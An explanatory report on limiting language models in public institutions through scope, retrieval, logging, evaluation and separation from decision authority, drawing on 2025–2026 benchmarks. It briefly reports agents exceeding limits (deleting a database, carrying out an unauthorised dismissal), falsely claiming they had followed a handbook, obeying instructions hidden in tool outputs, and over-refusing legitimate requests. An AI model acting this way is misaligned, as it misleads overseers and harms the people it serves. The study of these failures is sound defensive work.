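# Constraints on language models in institutions: scope, retrieval, logging, evaluation and decision authority

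## What does it mean to constrain a language model in an institution?

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. It cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Developers set the values in those layers beforehand by training the program on a very large amount of text. The program calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. According to the UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, such output has "a high measure of plausibility" but no guarantee of being correct.

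Public agencies, hospitals, courts, banks and universities use language models to answer questions, summarise files and draft text. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how to evaluate models for the Dutch government, covers summarising for civil servants who have many documents to read. Its advisory board also wanted tests using the City of Amsterdam's own data. People tend to start using the models before there are clear rules for doing so. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) cites a survey of UK public-service professionals in which 45% reported that generative AI was in use in their area of work and 32% reported clear guidance on it.

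Constraining a language model in an institution means limiting what staff can use it for, what information its answers are based on, and what its output can lead to. It also means keeping evidence that these limits hold.

### From model to deployment

Staff usually encounter a language model as part of a deployment, which also includes the model's instructions, documents, software, users and procedures. For example, a hypothetical but ordinary city housing office handles rent support, a benefit for tenants on low incomes. Its assistant answers staff questions about the rent-support rules and summarises case files.

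Suppose an officer asks whether the office can backdate support for a tenant who was in hospital when the deadline passed. Before the question reaches the model, software puts the system prompt, the office's standing instructions, in front of it. A search program then looks for passages on backdating in the office's rulebook and adds them. This step is called retrieval, and the documents it may search are the corpus. A guardrail, which is a separate check, may block or change the request before it reaches the model, and another may do the same to the answer before it reaches the officer. The software records each step, with the time, in a log. The officer then reads the answer and handles it under whatever procedures the office has set.

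Some deployments also include tools, which are programs that the model can call to open a file, send an email or change a record. An agent is a model that works through a task by making a series of these calls. The stakes depend more on a model's tools than on how well it writes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, places the decisive boundary in customer support between generating text and being authorised to act. For example, an assistant might draft the explanation of a refund but be unable to issue the refund without a separate check.

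### Five constraints and what they are for

The housing office puts five constraints on its assistant. The last concerns decision authority, the power to make an outcome take effect for a person or an institution.

| Constraint | Failure it limits | The housing office's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Confident answers on matters for which nobody prepared the deployment | The assistant answers questions on rent-support rules, summarises rent-support case files and turns away everything else. |
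| Retrieval from an approved corpus | Invented or outdated rules | Every answer on the rules rests on passages from the current rulebook and shows their paragraph numbers. |
| Logging | Disputes that nobody can settle afterwards | The software records each request, the retrieved passages, the output, the software versions and what the officer did next. |
| Evaluation | Faults that stay hidden until they hurt someone | Before launch and after every change, the office runs a fixed set of questions and case files for which it knows the right answers. |
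| Separation from decision authority | An error that takes effect on a tenant | The assistant has no means of changing a payment or sending a letter, and only a named officer who has read the case file can do either. |

A police force in England used a language model without most of these constraints. In October 2025 a safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had given the group a written risk report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that inspectors found no such match had taken place. The chief constable told them the force had used no AI tools for the report, but another interviewee said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose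 assistant. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable later conceded this in a letter to MPs. In the Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a speaker said the force had not yet authorised the use of AI, had not cross-checked the information, and had destroyed the notes of a relevant meeting.

Copilot was only part of the problem. The Commons Home Affairs Committee also found confirmation bias and a failure of "even basic due diligence", LBC reported, and the invented match was one of several inaccuracies. But constraints on the tool were clearly missing. Nobody had set its scope or given it an approved record of fixtures, and the force could not give a consistent account of whether anyone had used it. Formally, the advisory group made the decision to ban, not Copilot, but the tool's error still reached the group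 in a document issued under the police's name.

So the constraints work badly one at a time. Scope determines what to test, because an office can't write a fair set of test questions until it has said which questions its assistant should handle. Retrieval lets an officer check an answer by looking up the paragraph it cites. Logs provide evidence for the tests, and for resolving a complaint a tenant makes in March about an answer given in November. Separation limits the damage from errors the other constraints miss.

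An experiment by Kozachek and Srivastava shows how important a log can be. They built four simulated public-service workspaces, including one for a hospital planning its ward coverage, and asked ten models to write a short text file summarising the files in the directory. The agent produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the files that held the actual records in only half of all runs. Someone reading only the summary could easily miss this, but the researchers could count it because they had logged every action. Their models were mostly small or rather old, so the rate is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The housing office can also avoid the problem by having its software paste the case file into the prompt instead of relying on the model to open it.

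### Bounded and testable

Two words help to separate a real constraint from a statement of good intentions.

A deployment is *bounded* if someone can list its possible outputs and effects. Nobody can list every sentence a language model might produce, so for free text the list has to give kinds of output. The housing assistant can return an answer with paragraph numbers, a summary of one case file, or a refusal, each of which appears only on an officer's screen. It has no direct effect on any tenant's payment. If the office also let the assistant send emails, that would add only one kind of output, but the effects would be almost impossible to list, since an email to a landlord or a bailiff can lead to nearly anything.

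A constraint is *testable* if one can name an observation that would show it broken. For example, an office might require that no award, refusal or change of rent support takes effect unless a named officer has first opened the case file and then entered the decision with reasons. A changed payment with no officer's entry would show this constraint broken, and so would an entry time-stamped before the officer opened the file. "Staff remain in control" is not testable in this way. Even an officer who approves forty summaries an hour without opening a file is in control on some readings, so it is hard to think of anything the office might discover that would oblige it to withdraw the statement.

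An officer can still satisfy that version by opening a file, glancing at it and copying the summary. The office therefore needs a further claim, for instance that officers notice the error in at least nine out of ten summaries that misstate a fact on which a tenant's entitlement depends. It can check this with a planted-error test, in which it slips summaries with known errors into the ordinary flow of work, counts how many the officers catch, and corrects the rest before any decision goes out. The office chooses the nine-in-ten threshold itself, and the number of planted errors needed for a reliable count is a statistical question. The claim about entries concerns formal authority (who decides under the rules), while the claim about errors comes closer to effective authority (whose judgement in fact settles the outcome).

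### Telling the model, building it in, ordering the staff

An institution can impose any of these constraints by instruction, by software or by procedure, and the same rule works quite differently under each.

An instruction is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "answer only questions about rent support". It is easy to add, but Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls relying on it "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of Baracaldo's examples is an agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Still, instructions often work. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a system prompt and a user's request. Limits on topic and stance held in 93.8% of cases on average, but a ban on all tool calls held in only 53.2%. The best models were much more reliable, with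 GPT 5.4 averaging 98.3% across all the kinds of system-prompt rule. When users directly asked a model to break a rule, phrasing the rule more firmly raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%.

Conflicting text can also come from sources other than the user. When McCauley and colleagues hid it in a tool's output, the average fell to 69.6%, with one model at 5.4% and another, Claude Opus 4.6, at 100%. This matters for a housing office because its case files are full of letters that other people wrote.

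Long rulebooks are harder still to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 simulated office tasks, each under a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A run passed only if it met every requirement, and the best configuration passed 36.2% of its runs. In one task, the handbook allowed dismissals only with written authorisation by two named people, and a vice-president who was neither of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that the researchers examined, including one in which it searched for the authorisation and found none. Nearly all the failed runs ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook. These were long tasks with dozens of tool calls, and forgiving a single missed requirement roughly doubled the top scores, so the 36.2% pass rate is not a forecast for a question-answering assistant.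 The false reports of compliance are a more general warning, because they mean that an office cannot rely on a model's own account of whether it followed an instruction.

Checking the end result is not enough either. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) scored whether agents finished a task separately from whether they followed instructions on how to do it. In 30.6% of the failed attempts on tasks with such instructions, the agent met the outcome requirements but broke a rule along the way.

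Software can enforce a constraint regardless of what the model outputs. If the housing assistant has no password for the payments system, no wording in any prompt or letter will let it change a payment. A milder form is a gate, code that inspects each proposed action and rejects those that break a rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that such gates raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, from 29.6% to 42.0% on simulated airline service tasks. Most tasks still failed because a gate blocks a known class of wrong action but doesn't supply the right one.

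Software cannot make up for a badly written rule. An instruction fails on some share of requests, more or less unpredictably, whereas code fails the same way every time in every case its programmers forgot. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) notes that a gate with an incomplete rule can "preserve the wrong objective very reliably". Code also needs a rule precise enough to program. The gates in *NOMOS* (2026), compiled from written policies, govern tool calls but not what the model may say. In Baracaldo's account, exact code suits a list of forbidden words, but a ban on hateful speech needs another trained model to judge each case, and that model will also make mistakes. Many guardrails rely on such models, so they fail at some rate, much as instructions do, even though they are part of the software.

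Procedure means instructing people to do things such as read the file, check the paragraph, or use only the approved tool. It covers matters that code cannot inspect, but it depends on habit and workload and can lapse without leaving a trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system whose assistant drafts visit notes that clinicians are expected to review and edit. Months later, a cluster of patients has had late follow-up of abnormal test results. To learn whether the drafts contributed, investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted them nearly unchanged, but in many current deployments such details are scattered across several systems.

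This suggests that the housing office should enforce each constraint differently. The bar on changing payments belongs in software, because it is exact and a breach would be serious. The topic limit has to rely on an instruction and a guardrail, because "a question about rent support" has no exact definition, and the office should expect to measure how often they fail. The requirement to read the case file depends on office procedure. Software can help by blocking a decision until the officer has opened the file, but it cannot detect whether she read it.

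### Why better models do not remove the need

Models are quickly getting better at following instructions. On the more recent leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, the top score for the handbook tasks is 52.3%, by Claude Opus 5.5, up from 36.2% in July 2026. If the top score reached 99%, the office could rely more on its system prompt and might reasonably loosen some of its other rules.

The office would still have to know that the 99% applies to its own work, and a general score does not show whether the office loaded this year's rulebook or last year's. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) found no existing benchmark that met all its criteria for public bodies, and relevance to the public sector was among the widest gaps. Levinson and Feldman argue more broadly in *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) that success on separate tasks does not establish that a model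 is fit for use in practice.

The office would still have to answer for what its system does. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's customer follows an assistant's advice on a mortgage and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable. Loan officers had kept formal authority over lending throughout. The bank's investigators need to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had been given, and who had approved it. A tenant who appeals against a refusal of rent support is owed the same kind of answer, and the office could give it only if it had kept the records, even with a more capable model.

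## How narrow can a general model's job be made?

A language model installed in a housing office can still write poems, wills and computer programs, and the office has no practical way to remove these abilities. The office can write down what the assistant is for and make it harder for officers to use it for anything else, though some obstacles are much firmer than others.

### Writing the scope

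A scope can fit on one page. The housing office's has six entries.

| Entry | What the housing office writes |
|---|---|
| Users | Rent-support officers, signed in under their own names |
| Tasks | Answer questions about the rent-support rules; summarise one case file at a time |
| Permitted sources | The current rulebook for answers; the open case file for summaries |
| Permitted outputs | An answer with paragraph numbers, a summary, or a refusal |
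| Forbidden requests | Whether a particular tenant should get support; whether a tenant is honest; letters to tenants; other benefits |
| Requests outside the scope | A standard message that names the right team or colleague, and an entry in the log |

The list of forbidden requests is there for requests that sound in scope but aren't, even though anything missing from the tasks is already out of scope. For example, an officer might ask whether the rules allow backdating after a hospital stay, which is in scope, or whether the office should backdate a particular tenant's support, which is out of scope because it asks for a decision. To find more of these near misses, two officers could separately sort a hundred real requests into in-scope and out-of-scope. Wherever they disagree, the scope needs another sentence, since a model can hardly be expected to apply a distinction that is unclear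 to the officers.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) includes 21 scopes of this kind, written as system prompts. One is for BankHelper, an invented assistant that explains how to check a balance or activate a card. Its prompt sets out the role, the allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting attempts to override it, a fixed sentence for refusals, and some sample exchanges. It also instructs the assistant to drop the off-topic part of a mixed request and answer the rest.

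A longer scope prompt can work less well than a shorter one. The researchers added the parts of the prompt one at a time to test how much each helped. With only the opening description, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38% of plainly out-of-scope requests. If all the prompts follow BankHelper's order, the list of forbidden behaviour raised this to 32.55%, the rules against overriding to 73.45%, and the fixed refusal sentence to 84.64%. The sample exchanges and closing summary then lowered it to 70.69%. Mistral 24B became stricter with all requests as its prompt grew, and its acceptance of legitimate ones fell from 90.57% to 71.73%.

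### Five ways to enforce it

The weakest measure is to state the scope in the system prompt, because even a well-written instruction makes unwanted outputs rarer but can't rule them out. In the July 2026 tests by McCauley and colleagues, models told to keep to a list of allowed topics complied in an average of 97.1% of cases. Dictating the exact words of a refusal can backfire. When the prompt did so, DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, although a refusal in other words also counted as a failure. It's probably safer to have the model return a short code and the software display the standard message.

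A router is a classifier that sorts requests into fixed categories before the main model receives them. The software then sends a question about the rules to one prompt, a request for a summary to another, and anything else to the standard refusal. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, combines a router with guardrails.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared two ways of building a router. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, learned 150 categories from thousands of labelled examples, while Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the list of categories. RoBERTa labelled 96.0% of in-scope requests correctly but caught only 58.1% of out-of-scope ones. Haiku labelled 89.2% correctly and caught 85.6%. RoBERTa took about two milliseconds per request and Haiku about a second. When trained on half the categories and tested on the other half, RoBERTa scored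 0%, because it can't output a label it never learned. Haiku scored 93.9% on the same half. If the housing office added a second benefit to its assistant, it would have to retrain a router like RoBERTa but could give Haiku a longer list.

The general model keeps all its abilities when it handles a request that the router lets through, so many deployments add guardrails. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. A small classifier reads the system prompt and the user's request together and estimates the probability that the request is off-topic. The institution chooses the probability above which a request is blocked. Lowering this threshold stops more off-topic requests but also more legitimate ones.

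The agency had no real requests to learn from before launch, so its researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests. On pairs held back for testing, the best classifier caught 99% of off-topic requests, compared with 97% for GPT-4o given only an instruction. The classifier caught only 68% of attempts to obtain harmful content in JailbreakBench, a collection by other researchers that the team had paired with narrow system prompts. An office that tests its guardrail only on requests written by a model will probably overestimate how well it works on other requests.

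A guardrail after generation checks the answer rather than the question. This can be easier, because an answer about tax law can be recognised as such however the officer worded the question. Ordinary code can do some of the checking, such as confirming that every paragraph number in an answer exists in the rulebook. But a confident, wrong answer about rent support that cites a real paragraph number passes both guardrails.

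Fixed output formats are stricter. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) describes an assistant at a Brussels university hospital that uses structured decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software rules out any token that would break a set format. Suppose the housing assistant could return only "allowed", "not allowed" or "ask a supervisor", followed by a paragraph number. It could no longer write a poem, but it could still pick the wrong option. It would also have to give one of these three answers to a question about football, so the format needs a fourth option for refusals. Adding a free-text field for explanations would let the model produce most of what the format excluded.

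The strongest way to narrow a general model's job is to remove the chat box. For example, an officer opens a case file and presses a button marked "Summarise", and the software sends the model that file with a fixed prompt. She can't ask about anything else because there is nowhere to type. The summary can still be wrong, the model can still follow instructions contained in a letter in the file, and the officer can still treat the summary as a recommendation. Removing the chat box also doesn't limit what the model's tools can do, so those need separate permissions.

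### How well does an instruction hold?

Many assistants rely mainly on the system prompt. *OffTopicEval*, first published in September 2025, measures how well a prompt works without a router or guardrail. Lei and colleagues gave each model 21 system prompts in turn, making it an assistant for banking, travel booking, medical scheduling and so on. Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions, then 3,351 factual questions from an academic test in subjects such as astronomy and college chemistry, which it was supposed to refuse, and then disguised versions of those 3,351. With translations into Chinese and Hindi, this came to more than 220,000 requests per model. They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six commercial ones.

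Across the twelve models in the paper's main comparison of open-weight families, the average miss rates in English work out at about 30% for plain out-of-scope requests and 74% for disguised ones. The paper reports averages of 12.24% and 70.72%, but neither is an average over the 20 models. The first matches the English results of three of them, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. Those three missed 82.96% of disguised requests, which is 70.72 percentage points higher, so the second figure appears to be the rise in misses rather than the rate.

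Each model also gets a single score, the harmonic mean of *A*, the percentage of legitimate requests it accepts, and *R*, the average of its two refusal rates:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of legitimate requests and refused 99.32% of plain out-of-scope requests and 28.70% of disguised ones. The average refusal rate, *R*, is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and *R*, which is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. A harmonic mean is low when either rate is low, so an assistant that refuses everything scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 50.

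| Model (English, 2025) | Legitimate requests accepted (%) | Plain out-of-scope refused (%) | Disguised out-of-scope refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
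| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |

Mistral 24B and Qwen-3 235B scored two points apart, yet Mistral refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests and Qwen almost none. The housing office would do better with Qwen, since its officers have little reason to disguise a question. For a chatbot open to the public, Qwen's 28.70% on disguised requests would be a serious weakness. The score gives plain and disguised requests equal weight, which suits neither case particularly well.

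Averaging over the 21 assistants hides just as much variation. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.60% of plain requests and 68.92% of disguised ones, compared with 69.73% and 4.21% across all 21. But after answering one disguised request in that job, it refused only 52.99% of the plain requests that followed, which is a reason to start a new conversation for each question.

The test also avoids borderline questions. College chemistry has little to do with bank cards, and three people had to agree that each legitimate question was legitimate. Even a 99% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to an officer who asks whether to backdate a particular tenant's support.

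Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each a short instruction that the software adds after the user's request. The first is to forget the text above and go back to the system prompt. The second is to restate the request as briefly as possible. In both cases, the model must then begin its reply with "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it will answer. The first instruction raised Llama-3.3 70B's score by 41 points, to 94.99, and the model still accepted 98.29% of legitimate requests. It raised Qwen-3 30B's score by 27 points, to 91.86. The second instruction raised the two models' scores by 23 and 18 points, respectively.

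These are large gains for a few lines of text, but some models also began refusing many legitimate requests. With the reminder, Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of legitimate requests fell from 73.71% to 37.14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 96.67% to 56.57%. In Hindi, Mistral 24B's fell from 66.57% to 18.57%. Extra training was no safer. Qwen-3 4B's score dropped from 50.92 to 8.89 after the researchers trained it on examples of accepted and refused requests. An office that tries any such fix needs to retest legitimate questions as well as forbidden ones.

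All the models in *OffTopicEval* date from 2025 or earlier. The closest figures for newer models come from McCauley and colleagues (July 2026), who tested limits on topic and stance. Gemma 4 31B scored 98.6%, GPT 5.4 scored 97.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.7%. Their requests differed from those in *OffTopicEval*, so Gemma 4's result does not measure progress since Gemma 3. Scores depend heavily on the test. Qwen 3 235B was almost perfect on plain requests in *OffTopicEval* but scored only 72.6% in McCauley and colleagues' test. Agents with a goal to reach do worse than the newer models above. In *ScopeBench*, a pilot from September 2026, they broke the stated limits of their task in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of runs, depending on the model.

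### What narrowness costs

Every measure that stops out-of-scope requests also stops some legitimate ones. The better models of 2026 rarely refuse legitimate requests when only an instruction limits their scope. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models refused 0.46% of ordinary on-topic requests and failed to fulfil another 1.10%. Separate classifiers can block more legitimate requests, and how many depends on the mix of requests.

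Rodrigues and Vas's published scores imply that Haiku wrongly turned away about 3.5% of in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 0.2%. Suppose the housing office receives 1,000 requests a month, of which 50 are out of scope. Haiku would stop about 43 of the 50 but also refuse about 33 legitimate requests, while RoBERTa would stop about 29 and refuse about two. RoBERTa looks like the better choice if an out-of-scope answer only wastes an officer's time. But if the answer might end up in a letter to a tenant, the office may prefer Haiku and accept the 33 refusals, provided the standard message tells officers where to go next.

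Officers who are refused too often may turn to a public chatbot, where the office has no approved corpus, log or defined scope. Arnett, in the trade magazine *24×7*, reports that Boston Children's Hospital built its own chat tool partly to give staff an approved alternative to public chatbots. The hospital also added guided assistants for single jobs, for people who didn't know where to start. In one, staff upload a meeting transcript and choose the length and tone of the notes. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026.

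The article doesn't report how many staff used public chatbots before or after, so it can't show that a broader approved tool keeps people away from unapproved ones, though that seems likely. The easiest precaution is to review the requests a narrow tool refuses. If officers keep asking the housing assistant to draft letters, the office can build a second narrow tool for letters, with its own tests, before they turn to an unapproved one.

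### Fixed tasks and open chat in one hospital

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford's academic medical centre uses for both narrow tasks and open questions. ChatEHR gives a language model a patient's full record. Staff have built seven automations on it, each a fixed combination of prompt and data for one task, such as screening patients for hospice care or looking for signs of infection after surgery. Clinicians can also ask anything about a patient through a chat window inside the record system. In the first three months after launch, 1,075 trained users held about 23,000 sessions in the chat window.

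Testing an automation is fairly simple. Clinicians assemble a set of patient records with the correct answers, and the team reruns the set whenever the underlying model changes. Clinicians also mark results as they work, and they agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions. However, keeping the task narrow did not ensure good output. In an early pilot that drafted shift summaries for nurses, only one in eight drafts was usable. Because the task was narrow, the hospital found this out quickly.

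The chat window was much harder to evaluate. Shah and colleagues sorted its queries into 849 clusters of tasks, and only ten of the twenty most common clusters matched a task on the standard list of medical tasks they had been using to choose models. They concluded that benchmarks were not enough, so they sampled conversations and used another model to compare 719 summaries with the patients' records. On average, each summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Only about 5% of users gave any feedback.

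The hospital can give an error rate for hospice screening and notice when the rate changes. For the chat window, it has an estimate for summaries, which make up about 30% of queries, and much less for the rest. The figures don't show that fixed tasks are more accurate than chat, because the automations did different work and their errors were counted in different ways.

Open chat also lets users decide the scope in practice. At the Brussels hospital, physicians in workshops had mostly asked for better access to information. In the one-month pilot that followed, Griot and colleagues found that 25.1% of conversations opened with a request for possible diagnoses. The physicians may well have found this useful, and in one case the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. But suggesting diagnoses is much riskier than finding a document, and nobody had written it into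 the assistant's scope.

Shah and colleagues also use the chat window to try out ideas for new automations. The housing office could do the same by giving a few experienced officers an open chat for two months, reading their requests, and turning the most common ones into buttons.

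## What does retrieval guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Even with a narrow job, the housing assistant needs the current rent-support rules, which the city may have adopted after its model was trained. Retrieval supplies the rules along with each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many errors are still possible between the rulebook and the answer.

### From the rulebook to an answer

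Staff first choose the documents. The housing office puts the current rulebook in the corpus and leaves out drafts, old training slides and other cities' guidance. It also records the dates each edition was in force, because an appeal against a decision made in March depends on the rules that applied then. The software can then limit its search to the edition for the relevant date.

Next, software splits each document into passages, because the search compares a question with one passage at a time. Many systems cut at a fixed length. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used passages of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 120. The articles in the civil code it tested were so short that one passage could cover several. Short passages can cut a rule off from its conditions, while long ones bring in unrelated text. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao,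 Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tried lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian court decisions and found that longer passages generally worked better.

The software can search by keyword or by meaning. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Search by meaning uses a model that turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This search can match "in hospital" with "inpatient", which keyword search would miss.

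Neither keyword search nor search by meaning is always better. On the Canadian cases, keyword search put 19% of the relevant decisions among its first ten results, compared with 46% for the best system built on search by meaning. Das and colleagues found the opposite on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Keyword search returned passages covering 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for search by meaning. Search by meaning can also find the right topic but miss the legal point. For a test question from someone whose former partner kept coming back into the house uninvited, two of the systems in Zhao and colleagues' study returned a case in which police had entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission.

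Many systems then re-rank the results with a slower model, which compares the question with each of, say, forty passages and keeps the best ten. Re-ranking helped some of the Canadian systems but not others. *LexPath* (2026), a study of searching for legal articles, describes cases where re-ranking pushed the right article down the list, and notes that a general-purpose re-ranker may miss fine legal distinctions when the question is short.

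The software now puts the surviving passages into the prompt, numbered, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them. Adding more passages is not always safer, because models often overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. *SoK*, a review of retrieval designs by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), reports this problem and also notes that a single search depends heavily on how the user worded the question. In newer designs the model can read the first results and search again, which helps when the second search depends on what the first one found, but an early mistake can then affect every later step.

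### Declining to answer

If the retrieved passages don't settle the question, the assistant should decline. This is easy when the search returns nothing, since ordinary code can detect an empty list. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial products, one product, CustomGPT.ai, refused to answer 289 times, not counting planted test questions. In 258 of these refusals (89%), the search had returned nothing. Most wrong answers came with retrieved passages that were related to the question but did not settle it.

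An instruction to decline works better on some models than on others. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave four closely related models the same passages and the same instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. Refusal rates ranged from 15% to 52%.

A stricter design scores each claim and withholds the weak ones. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, built one for questions about Bangladesh's labour law. Its score depends on whether the cited passages exist, whether the quoted words appear in them, how well the passages ranked in the search, and how confident the model claimed to be. The system releases a claim only if its score reaches a threshold, τ. The researchers set τ using *n* examples that people had already labelled, choosing the lowest value for which

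*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(τ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *R*(τ) is the rate at which the system wrongly releases claims in those examples and α is the highest rate the institution will accept. With 100 examples and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine bad claims. On 500 test questions, the measured rate was 8.1% against a limit of 10%. The guarantee concerns the average rate, and it holds only if future questions resemble the labelled ones. A new benefit or a change in the law would require a new set of examples.

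### Access rights come before the search

Suppose the housing office later lets officers search past case files. Some of these are sealed to most staff, such as the files of tenants who have fled a violent partner. If the software searches every file and hides forbidden sources afterwards, the model may already have used a sealed file, and its answer could still contain the tenant's new address after the citation is removed.

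Filtering between the search and the model is safer but still flawed. The ten best passages might all come from sealed files, leaving the officer with no answer even though she was allowed to read the eleventh. If her question named a tenant, she might also infer from the unusual refusal that a sealed file on that person exists.

The software should therefore look up the officer's rights first and search only the passages she could open herself. This means storing access rights with every passage and updating them whenever the original file's rights change. The search should also run under the officer's own account. If it runs under a service account that can open everything, the protection depends on an instruction to the model, and such instructions sometimes fail.

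### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A supplier who describes an assistant's answers as "grounded in your documents" is promising only one of the properties below.

| Property | Meaning | A failure at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage found | The search returned the text that governs the question. | It returns the paragraph on late rent instead of late claims. |
| Groundedness | The retrieved passages support the answer's claims. | The paragraph allows three months and the answer gives six. |
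| Correctness | The answer is true of the rules that apply. | The answer accurately repeats last year's limit. |
| Completeness | The answer includes every condition on which the outcome depends. | It leaves out an exception. |
| Citation faithfulness | The claim came from the passage it cites. | The model produced the limit from its training and then cited a paragraph that happens to agree. |

A grounded answer can easily be wrong. Suppose paragraph 14 of the rulebook lets the office backdate support by up to three months for a tenant who was in hospital when the deadline passed. Paragraph 15 excludes cases where somebody else had authority to claim for the tenant. An officer asks about a tenant who was in hospital but doesn't mention that the tenant's daughter has this authority, because the officer has no reason to think it matters.

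The search returns paragraph 14, which mentions hospital, backdating and the deadline. Paragraph 15 mentions none of these and ranks too low to reach the model. The assistant answers that the office can backdate by up to three months and cites paragraph 14. That paragraph fully supports the answer and may well be its source. But the advice is wrong for this tenant, and an officer who checks paragraph 14 won't see the error unless she reads on to paragraph 15.

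Faria and colleagues describe this as a routine effect of splitting statutes at a fixed length, which separates rules from their exceptions. Their system splits the text according to the statute's numbering and stores a link between each exception and its rule. When the search finds the rule, the software can use the link to fetch the exception, however poorly the exception matches the question. This would have fixed the answer about the hospital, but it can't recover an exception in another document if nobody has recorded a link to it. *Legal-DC* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, reports a similar weakness, in which systems tend to fail on questions with several conditions when the search satisfies only some of them.

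### What the legal studies found

Law has produced the most detailed evidence on retrieval, partly because vendors made strong claims for it. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions that they had registered publicly in advance. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval but far more often than the advertising suggested.

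The best tool, Lexis+ AI, gave accurate and properly cited answers to 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often but gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%. The researchers chose hard questions, including some with false premises and some about overturned cases, so these are not rates for everyday legal work. The products have also changed since spring 2024.

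Two sets of results from 2026 use newer models and count errors claim by claim. Das and colleagues built eight systems by combining two search methods with four models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. They asked 149 questions about the GDPR in English and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code in French. GPT-4 wrote the questions and a legal expert checked them. The follow-up, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), reports that between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

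Most of the flawed answers contained only one unsupported claim, which makes these answers hard to spot. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. On average, 1.5% of an answer's claims were unsupported, but 20% of its answers contained at least one.

These rates count only claims that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports, so they would miss the grounded but wrong advice about the tenant in hospital. The researchers also give a stricter count of only contradicted claims, but the software used for it missed most contradictions in a check against an expert's labels. It found one of seven in the GDPR answers and eight of 24 in the civil code answers.

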